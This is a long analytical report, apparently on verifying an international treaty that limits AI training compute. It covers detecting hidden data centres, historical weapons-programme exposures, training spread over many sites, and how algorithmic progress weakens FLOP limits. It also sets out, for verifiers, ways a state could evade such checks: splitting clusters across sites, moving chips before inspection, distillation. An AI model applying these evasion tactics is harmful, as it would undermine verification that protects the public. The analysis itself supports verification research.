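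Efficient chips would help a cheat less than the table suggests. The newest American chips save the most electricity, but they would also be the easiest to track from the factory. The old chips in China are the hardest to count, and a covert cluster of H100s would still need 13 MW for every 10,000 chips. Smugglers have already brought some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips into China, however, and China could also hide chips of its own, although Huawei's use more electricity per operation than Nvidia's latest.

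### Heat, cooling and satellite images

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which an operator has to release somewhere even if the building is hidden from view. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging especially promising for this reason. But steelworks, smelters and power stations release far more heat than a data centre, so infrared images are most useful where a building is hot and its declared purpose doesn't explain the heat.

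The cooling equipment is easier to recognise. Epoch AI says a modern AI data centre needs so much cooling that the equipment extends outside the building, usually around it or on the roof. Its researchers found a new Amazon data centre in Mississippi by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of satellite detection at about 10 MW, which it equates with 10,000 H100s. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above that size but may miss smaller ones. The figure does not account for attempts to evade detection. Because the limit is on power, the compute that fits under it grows as chips become more efficient. After three years of 1.6-fold annual gains, a 10 MW site could hold about 40,000 H100e, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months even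 at DeepSeek's speed.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That share is low given that most of the owners were not hiding anything, but Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites. It has traced far more of the chips, 15.7 million, to particular companies. Epoch AI told 404 Media, in *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. It also warned that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it.

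An intelligence agency would have sharper images, more analysts and secret sources, but nobody outside government knows how much smaller a site it could find.

The seabed is the only hiding place that researchers have publicly studied in detail. Teague and colleagues concluded that heat from a working underwater data centre would seldom reveal it outside shallow, calm water, and that listening for it would work only slightly better. Construction would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables required, and commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their position. The largest sealed module that Microsoft tested on the seabed drew 240 kW, so a 150 MW cluster would need about 600 modules of that size. Teague and colleagues therefore think that a cheat would be more likely to build underground or disguise the data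 centre as an industrial site.

### Construction, suppliers and money

Hiding a data centre from one kind of observation usually means buying something unusual, hiring more people or taking longer. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In that time the builders clear ground, bring in electrical equipment and install cooling, and analysts can compare images from month to month. A cheat who converted an existing hall would skip most of this work but would still have to add cooling, because few ordinary buildings can remove heat as fast as thousands of AI chips produce it.

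Besides chips, a cluster needs network switches (292 in a standard design for 8,192 chips), fibre cables, transformers, pumps and backup power. Baker and colleagues list data-centre suppliers' records among the ways to find a hidden site, and Wasil and colleagues would add customs records. A verifier might notice that a little-known company had imported thousands of optical parts but declared no data centre. The method is weakest for equipment that China makes itself, which includes most of the equipment above.

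Buying chips also leaves financial records. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, 10,000 cost around $310 million, 28,000 cost $875 million and 100,000 cost $3.1 billion, excluding the building. If Amodei is right that China could hide $1 billion of economic activity but would struggle to hide $10 billion, the two smaller clusters could be hidden and the largest is a borderline case.

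Foreign investigators would also see little of a payment between two Chinese state companies at a Chinese bank. Wasil and colleagues describe an American bank whose report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million, but that bank was required to report to the government seeking the information. Financial intelligence would work best on purchases that cross a border, such as smuggled chips from Malaysia paid for through Singapore.

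### People who know

Developing large AI models has taken large teams. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the builders, electricians and technicians, who would also know where the chips were.

A large AI data centre still needs technicians after its machines are installed. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Many repairs require someone to unplug and reseat a part by hand. Vehicles and shift workers would therefore keep arriving at a secret site, and if it were disguised as a warehouse, its operators would need to explain the night shift.

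A halt in publishing can also be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A verifier could watch for well-known AI researchers who leave their employers and stop publishing, though many already work for companies that publish little.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no outside signal does, including what a building is for. Baker and colleagues propose formal programmes with anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings between inspectors and employees, so that a government could not easily keep a particular person away from inspectors. Wasil and colleagues cite the American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties. In 2018 it awarded $83 million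 to three people who had exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese project would risk prison or worse, so a reward would have to come with a way for the whole family to leave the country.

The number of people on a secret project matters more than how willing any one of them is to talk. Suppose each person has a 0.5 percent chance per year of telling the other side, and each decides independently. With 500 people, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. With 50 people, it is 22 percent. In reality the choices would not be independent, because a security service would vet and watch everyone and act quickly after one leak to prevent another. A cheat would still have reason to keep the team small. Baker and colleagues expect that AI systems could take over some of the engineering, which would make small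 teams more practical.

Inspectors can learn from interviews even when employees do not intend to reveal anything. They ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for conflicting answers. A group can agree on a lie, but each member then has to keep it consistent when answering unexpected questions. However, inspectors need to know whom to interview. Staff at declared laboratories might know of colleagues who had been transferred, but the people at the secret site would not appear on any list.

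Spying does not require the other side's permission. Intelligence agencies can recruit an official, intercept a call or break into a supplier's computers, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA's nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national agencies. But a government may refuse to show its evidence because that would expose the source. The unnamed American official who said DeepSeek had used banned chips did not explain how the government knew. Under a treaty, the United States might be certain that China was cheating but fail to persuade its allies.

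### Inspecting a suspect site

Inspectors who enter a hall can see whether it contains AI chips or furnaces, which images and rumours cannot settle. The MIRI draft's 20 visits a year in any one country would be far too few to check a list of several hundred sites, so inspections are useful only if other evidence has already narrowed the search.

The draft's 24-hour notice period would also give the host some time to move the chips. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers holding 10,000 chips would weigh roughly 160 tonnes, which a convoy of lorries could remove. That would leave an empty hall with power and cooling for 13 MW and no obvious purpose, and satellites might photograph the lorries. In June 1991 Iraq tried to move its uranium-enrichment equipment away from UN inspectors, who followed the trucks and photographed them while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.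 The photographs exposed the programme almost as well as the equipment would have.

Military sites are harder to inspect. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments would have innocent reasons to be reluctant to admit inspectors to data centres that run classified networks. A treaty could let the host cover documents and screens while inspectors counted the chips, but negotiators would have to agree on the procedure in advance.

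### Training spread over many sites

Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have the same computing power as one site with 100,000. Each of the twenty would draw about 6 MW, below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to work reliably. Whether the sites could train one model together depends mainly on bandwidth, the amount of data the links between them can carry each second.

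In the usual arrangement, every site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each step, the sites average their proposed corrections, which means sending one number for every parameter. A model the size of V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at 32 bits each, one exchange is about 21 trillion bits. A fast long-distance link of 100 billion bits a second would take about 215 seconds to carry it. If the training step took 10 seconds, the chips would be idle 96 percent of the time.

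Researchers have found two ways to reduce the traffic:

- Each site trains alone for many steps before the sites average their results, which is the idea behind DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023.
- The sites round off the numbers they send, for example from 32 bits to 8.

If the sites average after every 100 steps and send 8-bit numbers, they send 1/400 as much data. In the example, the chips would pause for 54 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of work, losing about 5 percent of their time. The copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, so a developer gets a somewhat worse model from the same number of operations. Scher and Thiergart suppose that splitting a run over 20 sites might cost 30 percent more, which they say a state could easily afford.

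Distance matters much less. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, which is negligible when an exchange takes a minute. Webster's argument that delays between sites would push a covert programme towards a single campus holds when developers divide each step of the calculation among distant chips, but not when every site has its own copy of the model.

Developers have already trained models across several sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centres joined by very fast private links. Public estimates of the number of chips range from about 49,000 to 78,000, though Google has not published a figure or said how many data centres took part. Groups working over the ordinary internet have done much smaller runs. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using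 up to 112 H100s on three continents. By the formula used for V3, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026 Covenant-72B's developers reported what they called the largest run of this kind, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about half of the MIRI draft's threshold for a ban and one two-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations. But the volunteers who trained Covenant-72B were strangers whose machines joined and left during training. A government that laid its own fibre between twenty permanent sites would be in a position closer to Google's than to the volunteers'.

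Splitting a cluster across several sites makes it much harder to find by looking for unusual power use, heat and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity is the first part of a treaty to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Chip accounting and informants do not depend on the size of the sites, and twenty sites need more landlords, guards and technicians than one, so more people could report them. Baker and colleagues therefore expect whistleblower programmes and checks on who holds each chip to keep working even when the searches fail.

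More sites also give investigators more chances to find one. If each of twenty sites independently had a 5 percent chance of exposure in a year, investigators would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. If each had a 1 percent chance, the figure would be 18 percent. Splitting protects a cheat only if it makes each site much harder to find than a single large one would be. Finding one undeclared site with 5,000 AI chips would be enough to prove a violation, even if the other nineteen stayed hidden.

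### What exposed secret weapons programmes

States have hidden weapons programmes from hostile intelligence agencies before, some for a very long time:

| Programme | Began | Outsiders had firm evidence | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, after the 1972 ban | About 1973 | 1989 to 1992 | Defectors, then a Russian admission |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections |
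| Iraqi biological weapons | About 1985 | 1995 | Import records, then a defector |
| Iranian enrichment research | 1985 | 2002 to 2003 | Exiles' disclosure, then inspections |
| Iran's buried plant at Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies |

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst case for verification. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union could maintain this story because the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect. In 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described a network of laboratories far larger than Western agencies had believed. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

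Iraq hid nuclear work from inspectors. The IAEA visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year while Iraqi scientists worked secretly in other buildings at the same complex. Iraq built its main enrichment plant at Tarmiya, without a security fence. David Kay, a leader of the inspections after the war, later said the plant received its electricity underground from a 150 MW substation several kilometres away. That is slightly more power than 100,000 H100s would need. Western analysts had not recognised that Tarmiya was an enrichment plant.

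The import records in the biological case are the closest parallel to chip accounting. UN inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of the medium in which laboratories grow bacteria. They established that some 17 tonnes of it were missing before they could show where it had gone. Hospitals could not have used nearly that much. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, and it admitted much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month.

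Iran kept small-scale enrichment research secret for about 17 years, but its large plants came to light much sooner. Exiles revealed the one at Natanz in August 2002, about two years after construction began. The American, British and French leaders announced the discovery of Fordow in September 2009, although Iran had dug it into a mountain on a military site. Neither plant had started enriching uranium when it was revealed. Long construction gave investigators time, and Iran's experience suggests that large plants were harder to hide than small-scale research.

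Intelligence can also produce false alarms. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on a defector's invented story about mobile biological laboratories, and investigators found none after the war. A verifier who treated every defector's account as proof would eventually accuse a country that was complying.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Limits on AI would be easier to verify in some ways than limits on nuclear or biological weapons. An AI treaty could require inspectors to look for undeclared sites from the start, whereas the IAEA began doing so seriously only in the 1990s. Commercial satellites now photograph places that only governments could examine in the 1980s. Advanced chips also come from very few factories, whereas a state can grow bacteria in equipment made for vaccines or beer.

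Other differences from uranium enrichment make it easier to cheat on AI limits. Inspectors can find uranium particles on a wiped surface years later, but a training run leaves no such trace in a hall once the operator has removed the chips and erased the disks. Enrichment plants are rare, so finding one is close to proof of cheating, whereas ordinary companies run data centres everywhere. Bombing or sealing an enrichment plant stops it making more uranium, but by the time inspectors reach a data centre, someone may already have copied the finished model onto a few drives and taken it away.

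Time is the largest difference. Iraq and Iran needed years to build their plants and would have needed more time to produce enough material for a bomb. A state that already had 28,000 undeclared H100s and a converted hall could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months at DeepSeek's speed. Even the two to three years it took to expose Fordow would be too long, unless investigators noticed the project while the state was still collecting the chips and preparing the building.

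## How fast do better algorithms weaken a compute limit?

With DeepSeek's software, a covert project would need about 28,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. But if developers keep finding better methods, training a dangerous model will take less compute. If the compute needed for a given result fell to a sixth every year, then after three years the project could get the same result in four months with about 130 chips, which fit in four racks. A treaty that banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would also permit stronger models each year.

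Both effects depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better training data counts towards it as well as better mathematics. Researchers express the gains as effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × FLOP performed

If a new method reaches an old score with a quarter of the FLOP, the efficiency gain is fourfold, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method matches one of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old. Hernandez and Brown made early use of this measure in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year.

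### How researchers estimate the rate

Measuring effective compute directly would mean training, say, a 2019 design on a 2025 budget to see how well it did, and few people would pay for that. Researchers instead use existing models. They need each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its ability, but many developers keep their compute secret, and standard tests (benchmarks) soon become too easy to separate new models.

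The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which used a statistical model to separate the effects of better methods and more compute in 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means efficiency improved by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The study covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and its data end in 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. It also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho has since called one critic's objection to that assumption "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", because the true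 rate could be far slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried again with newer models. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. Their estimate takes four steps:

1. Combine 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.
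2. Compare models of different sizes that one developer built with the same recipe. The differences between them give k, which averages 0.168.
3. Use that k to work out b for the other models. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year.
4. Convert the rise in b into compute: e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. The weakest part of this estimate is k, which relates compute to capability, because only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, had enough public data to estimate it. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. Because k is in an exponent, small differences in it change the result a lot. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain each year, and the Llama 3.1 family implies a 20-fold gain. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

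*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a much faster rate. Aaron Scher, the first-named drafter of the MIRI treaty, took an index that averages ten benchmarks and divided it into levels five points apart. For each level, he fitted a line through the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less compute than any before. The median slope implied that the compute needed to reach a level fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most put the factor at about 60.

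The slopes range from 2 times a year at one level to nearly 30,000 at another. At the level with the highest slope, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to qualify, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet qualified about a week later with far less compute. Algorithms could not have improved that much in a week. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspected outlier, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. His overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate lies between 2 and 200.

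Much of the gap between 6 and 60 comes from measuring different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a known capability. These developers know the capability is possible, and they can train on the outputs of the model that reached it first. Ho and colleagues studied the methods behind the most capable models and excluded models they knew had learned from stronger ones. Catch-up is probably faster. The economic model *GATE* (2025) includes the same caveat, that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for old capabilities faster than they make new ones possible.

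Later estimates still differ. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho's personal best guess for algorithmic progress was 10 times a year across all kinds of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and found that progress shared by all developers amounted to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3 times a year, which is close to Ho's first figure. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years, from roughly 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a run reaching that score would have needed approval in 2023 but no report by 2025.

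### Three years under a fixed limit

If methods improve at a steady rate and nobody changes the limit, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP gains value like a bank deposit at a very high rate of interest:

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Gain after three years | Time until a permitted run is worth 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho's 2024 study | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 216 times | 2.6 years |
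| 10 times | Ho's 2026 guess | 1,000 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | Scher's weighted average | 216,000 times | 1.1 years |

The last column matters most to a verifier because it shows how long the low limit's safety margin would last. If danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods available when the treaty starts, the margin is a factor of 100, and better algorithms would use it up in two to four years at the middle rates. Scher and colleagues hope for a halt lasting decades. They accept that models trained at their limit would grow more capable, and they would let the treaty's members change the numbers once it is in force.

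Better algorithms would also weaken the draft's lowest tier. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, then after three years an unreported run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the original algorithms, more than twice the original threshold for the ban.

The 60-fold rate cannot continue for three years as the table implies. A permitted run would then be worth about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs to date only somewhere above 10²⁶. Scher's rate applies to catching up with capabilities that some model has already reached. It could carry permitted runs quickly towards the best models that existed when the treaty began, but progress would then slow to whatever rate applies at the frontier. That catch-up would defeat a treaty meant to keep today's strongest capabilities out of most hands, but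 it would do less harm to one meant to prevent anything stronger.

The slower rates might not last either, because some of the largest gains can happen only once. If efficiency had improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in model design can explain so much and credits much of the gain to better data. GPT-2's developers trained it mostly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how, by 2025, developers were using far larger scrapes of the web and training classifiers to pick out the most useful pages. Later improvements to the data may be smaller, although developers can also have models write new training text.

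AI could speed up algorithmic progress instead. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress simply by running, with no large training run for a treaty to forbid. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which tracks contributions to OpenAI's programming tool Codex, shows early signs of AI helping with such research, though this is still a long way from automating it. The share of working days on which Codex contributors merged code representing very high effort rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

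### Lowering the limit each year

Negotiators could cancel the gains by lowering the limit at the same rate. To keep its original effect after three years, the ban would have to start at:

| Yearly gain | Limit after three years | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.4 days |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5 minutes |

If algorithms became 6 times more efficient each year, the ban threshold would have to fall below the level at which the draft now begins to require reports. A university group with two servers could then break the treaty in a few days. The largest cluster allowed without registration would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to one in about a year and a half. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous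 model.

In principle, a developer who trains language models with the newest methods would lose nothing, because they could reach the same capability with less compute. People in fields that improve more slowly would lose a lot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result in image classification halves every nine months, or falls about 2.5-fold a year. If the limit fell sixfold a year, the largest permitted image model after three years would have about 7 percent as much effective compute as the largest one permitted at the start, even though image models were never the concern. Barnett would allow some training for narrow, safe purposes, but inspectors would then have to check that a run declared as medical imaging really was one.

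Lowering the limit at the wrong rate would also cause problems. If the limit fell sixfold a year while methods improved threefold, permitted models would lose half their effective compute every year; if the rates were reversed, their effective compute would double. With published estimates running from 1 to 60, a fixed schedule would be little better than a guess. It would be wiser to test the strongest permitted models each year and adjust the limit according to what they can do, though both governments would have to agree on the tests, and either could delay a change if it disliked the result.

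### Capability that the FLOP count misses

A limit on the total FLOP of a training run is based on the assumption that more FLOP means more capability. That used to be a good rule for pre-training. Developers now have three ways to get around the limit, and the treaty would have to deal with each differently.

**Reinforcement learning.** According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all grew out of the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and reinforcement learning alone. GPT-5 is 0.56 points above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, about as much as the best models usually gain in a year. With their average k, GPT-4.5's methods would have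 needed about 28 times as much compute to close that gap (e^(0.56 / 0.168) ≈ 28).

This makes a FLOP count a less reliable guide to danger, but a treaty can still count the operations used in reinforcement learning, as the MIRI draft does under its separate limit on post-training. The gains may also vary by skill. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted the best scores that models reached for a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked later models against the fit. The fit held on four of six benchmarks, with errors below 2 percent, but later models increasingly exceeded it in mathematical reasoning. A treaty that measured models by pre-training compute might therefore limit some skills much more effectively than others.

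A reasoning model can do better on a problem by using more compute when it answers, without any further training. A rough rule from Villalobos and Atkinson, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is that developers can cut the compute a model needs to answer by a factor of 10 if they use 10 to 100 times as much to train it. By the same rule, a model trained at the limit might match one trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute if it used ten times as much on each answer. That could use up the whole margin in the MIRI draft, although the tradeoff surely has limits and nobody has shown that it holds for dangerous skills.

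The cost would not deter everyone. Scher mentions an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and a criminal who could pay $24 could probably pay $240. Larger uses would be easier to detect. Barnett points out that if a model needed a lot of compute at the time of use to become dangerous, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. So the risk from this route is greatest for small tasks that are valuable to an attacker.

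Distillation weakens a compute limit because the student model's FLOP count does not include the teacher's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3 percent of the compute. If a strong model already exists, a developer can come close to its capabilities while staying far below the limit. OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek show how hard it is for outsiders to prove that a developer has done this.

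Ho notes, however, that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known capability but does not let a developer reach new capabilities with the same compute. One commenter on Scher's post argued that the outlook for governance would be less grim if distillation explained most of the catch-up, because somebody would still have to train the compute-intensive teacher model first. Under an effective treaty, nobody would train one, so governments would mainly have to guard the strongest existing models, including unreleased ones.

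### Do better algorithms need compute?

The sceptics' argument holds only if a team in an ordinary office can find better algorithms. The team could think of one with little more than whiteboards, but it would need experiments to learn whether the algorithm works. The history of the field suggests that testing the most valuable ideas takes large experiments.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They first took a small modern model and removed improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. Together, including the change of basic design, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

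They then trained two designs at a range of sizes. The older one was the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. The newer one was the Transformer, which can compare all parts of a passage at once and which nearly every leading language model uses. At a low level of performance, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. At a higher level it needed a twenty-ninth. Extending both lines to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they arrived at a total gain of 3,360 times. Two changes accounted for 88 percent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale:

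- the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, worth 352 times at that size
- a better division of the compute budget between a larger model and more text, worth 3.7 times

Both gains grow with scale. For someone with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might have been equivalent to having about 20 times as much compute, less than the gain from better chips over the same period.

Small experiments can mislead. In 2020 researchers published rules for dividing the budget, which other developers followed. Later work found that the rules were wrong, partly because the test models had been too small. The mistake made almost no difference at small sizes, so nobody noticed it. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

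Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from different tests. His team added known improvements to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times, compared with the 10 to 50 times or more that the literature credits to the Transformer at large scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, looked unimpressive when researchers introduced it in 2019 and became important only when models outgrew their chips' memory. Josephson expects hardware restrictions to slow algorithmic progress without stopping it.

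This evidence has important limits. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the results by several orders of magnitude. They did not test improvements in data or reinforcement learning, which seem to account for much of the recent progress. Ho points out that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that appear only at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper on how AI might speed up its own development, lists estimates of efficiency at several scales among the data that researchers still lack.

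Another weakness is that the researchers saw the Transformer's growing advantage with an amount of compute too small to detect under any treaty. Sixteen H100s can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP in about a minute. It helped enormously that the researchers knew in advance which design to test, but a team that measured how its ideas improve with size, instead of testing each at one size, might find a good one with little compute. In a related objection to Josephson's argument, Tom Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest ones. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. The MIRI draft would require those clusters to be registered, though a state might well hide the smaller ones.

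Mertens and colleagues found the largest differences in efficiency among smaller models, which seems to contradict the view that efficiency gains favour scale. They estimate that Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers. Microsoft's Phi models are a standard example of training on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. If synthetic data explains the advantage, the estimate leaves out some of the compute behind it, which went into the models that wrote the text.

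### Limits on runs and limits on chips

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold among the top models in their data. A limit would immediately remove that source of progress. But their data end in March 2025, a few months before GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 with less compute, so the share is probably lower now.

How much a treaty would slow the remaining algorithmic progress depends on whether it limits single runs or the total compute that developers can use. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and the treaty forbids any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. At the drafters' assumed speed, its chips could perform 1,000 runs of that size in four months. The company could no longer compete by building one very large model, so it would have a strong incentive to use its compute to find better methods for training small ones.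 A limit on single runs might therefore speed up the algorithmic progress that weakens it.

A cap on all the compute available for training and experiments would tend to slow the decay, because researchers could test fewer ideas and could not discover gains that appear only above the permitted size. The most favorable evidence for such a cap comes from Gundlach and colleagues' figures, in which changes that work equally well at every size contributed only 2.6-fold of the 3,360-fold gain. If future progress under a cap resembled those changes alone, the hundredfold margin would last for decades. Planning on that would be rash, because the figure leaves out data and reinforcement learning, and because anyone allowed to use 10²⁴ FLOP could still find gains that need 10²³ FLOP to appear. Nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve when compute stays flat, because compute has grown for as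 long as the field has kept records.

The sceptics are therefore right that a fixed FLOP limit weakens as algorithms improve, and two to four years is a reasonable guess at how long the MIRI draft's margin would last at current rates. But they wrongly treat algorithmic progress as independent of compute. A treaty could make the margin last longer by capping experiments as well as final runs, and by revising the limit as permitted models improve. Scher and colleagues would also restrict algorithmic research itself.

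## What could inspectors check inside known data centres and laboratories?

A government might be able to break a compute limit inside a declared data centre, which already has chips, electricity, cooling and a staff whose presence nobody questions. The operator could report that all 100,000 of its H100s were answering customers' questions, but use 10,000 of them to train a banned model. Inspectors would find the right number of chips with the right serial numbers, and satellite images would show nothing new.

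At the speed the MIRI drafters assume, 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in four months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a tenth of that capacity, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a thousandth. Inspectors who could explain 95 percent of the work at a site of that size would therefore rule out the larger run but not the smaller one. Across China, with almost two million H100e, an unexplained 5 percent would be the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and developers can train one model across many sites.

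### Checking the work of a chip

Workload verification, which checks that a declared site does the work its operator reports, starts with a record of what each chip did. The operator can keep the record private and give inspectors only its hash, a short string computed from the record. Changing even one character of the record changes the hash, so the operator cannot alter the record unnoticed once inspectors hold the hash. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would issue signed receipts for the chips' work and combine them into broader claims, such as that a job stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would learn that the claim was true without seeing the model or the data.

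A state that extracted a chip's secret key could sign false records, so inspectors also need to test whether the record is true.

Inspectors can check an operator's records by repeating some of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for companies that rent out AI models. The provider divides a job into blocks and records hashes of the data at the start and end of each. A checker takes a block's recorded starting point, redoes the calculation and compares the result with the record. Each block depends only on its own starting point, so checkers can test a few blocks without repeating the whole job. If a tenth of the site's chips trained a banned model, the operator would have to invent about a tenth of its records. Inspectors who picked 50 blocks at random would have a 0.5 percent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing every invented one.

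Two chips running the same model on the same inputs can give slightly different results, because rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. To avoid accusing honest operators, a verifier has to allow some difference, but not so much that an operator could substitute another model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical test for this, for models that are answering questions. The operator declares the model, the numerical precision and the random seed used to choose among likely tokens. The verifier runs the same inputs through the declared model and measures whether the operator's outputs differ by more than rounding would explain.

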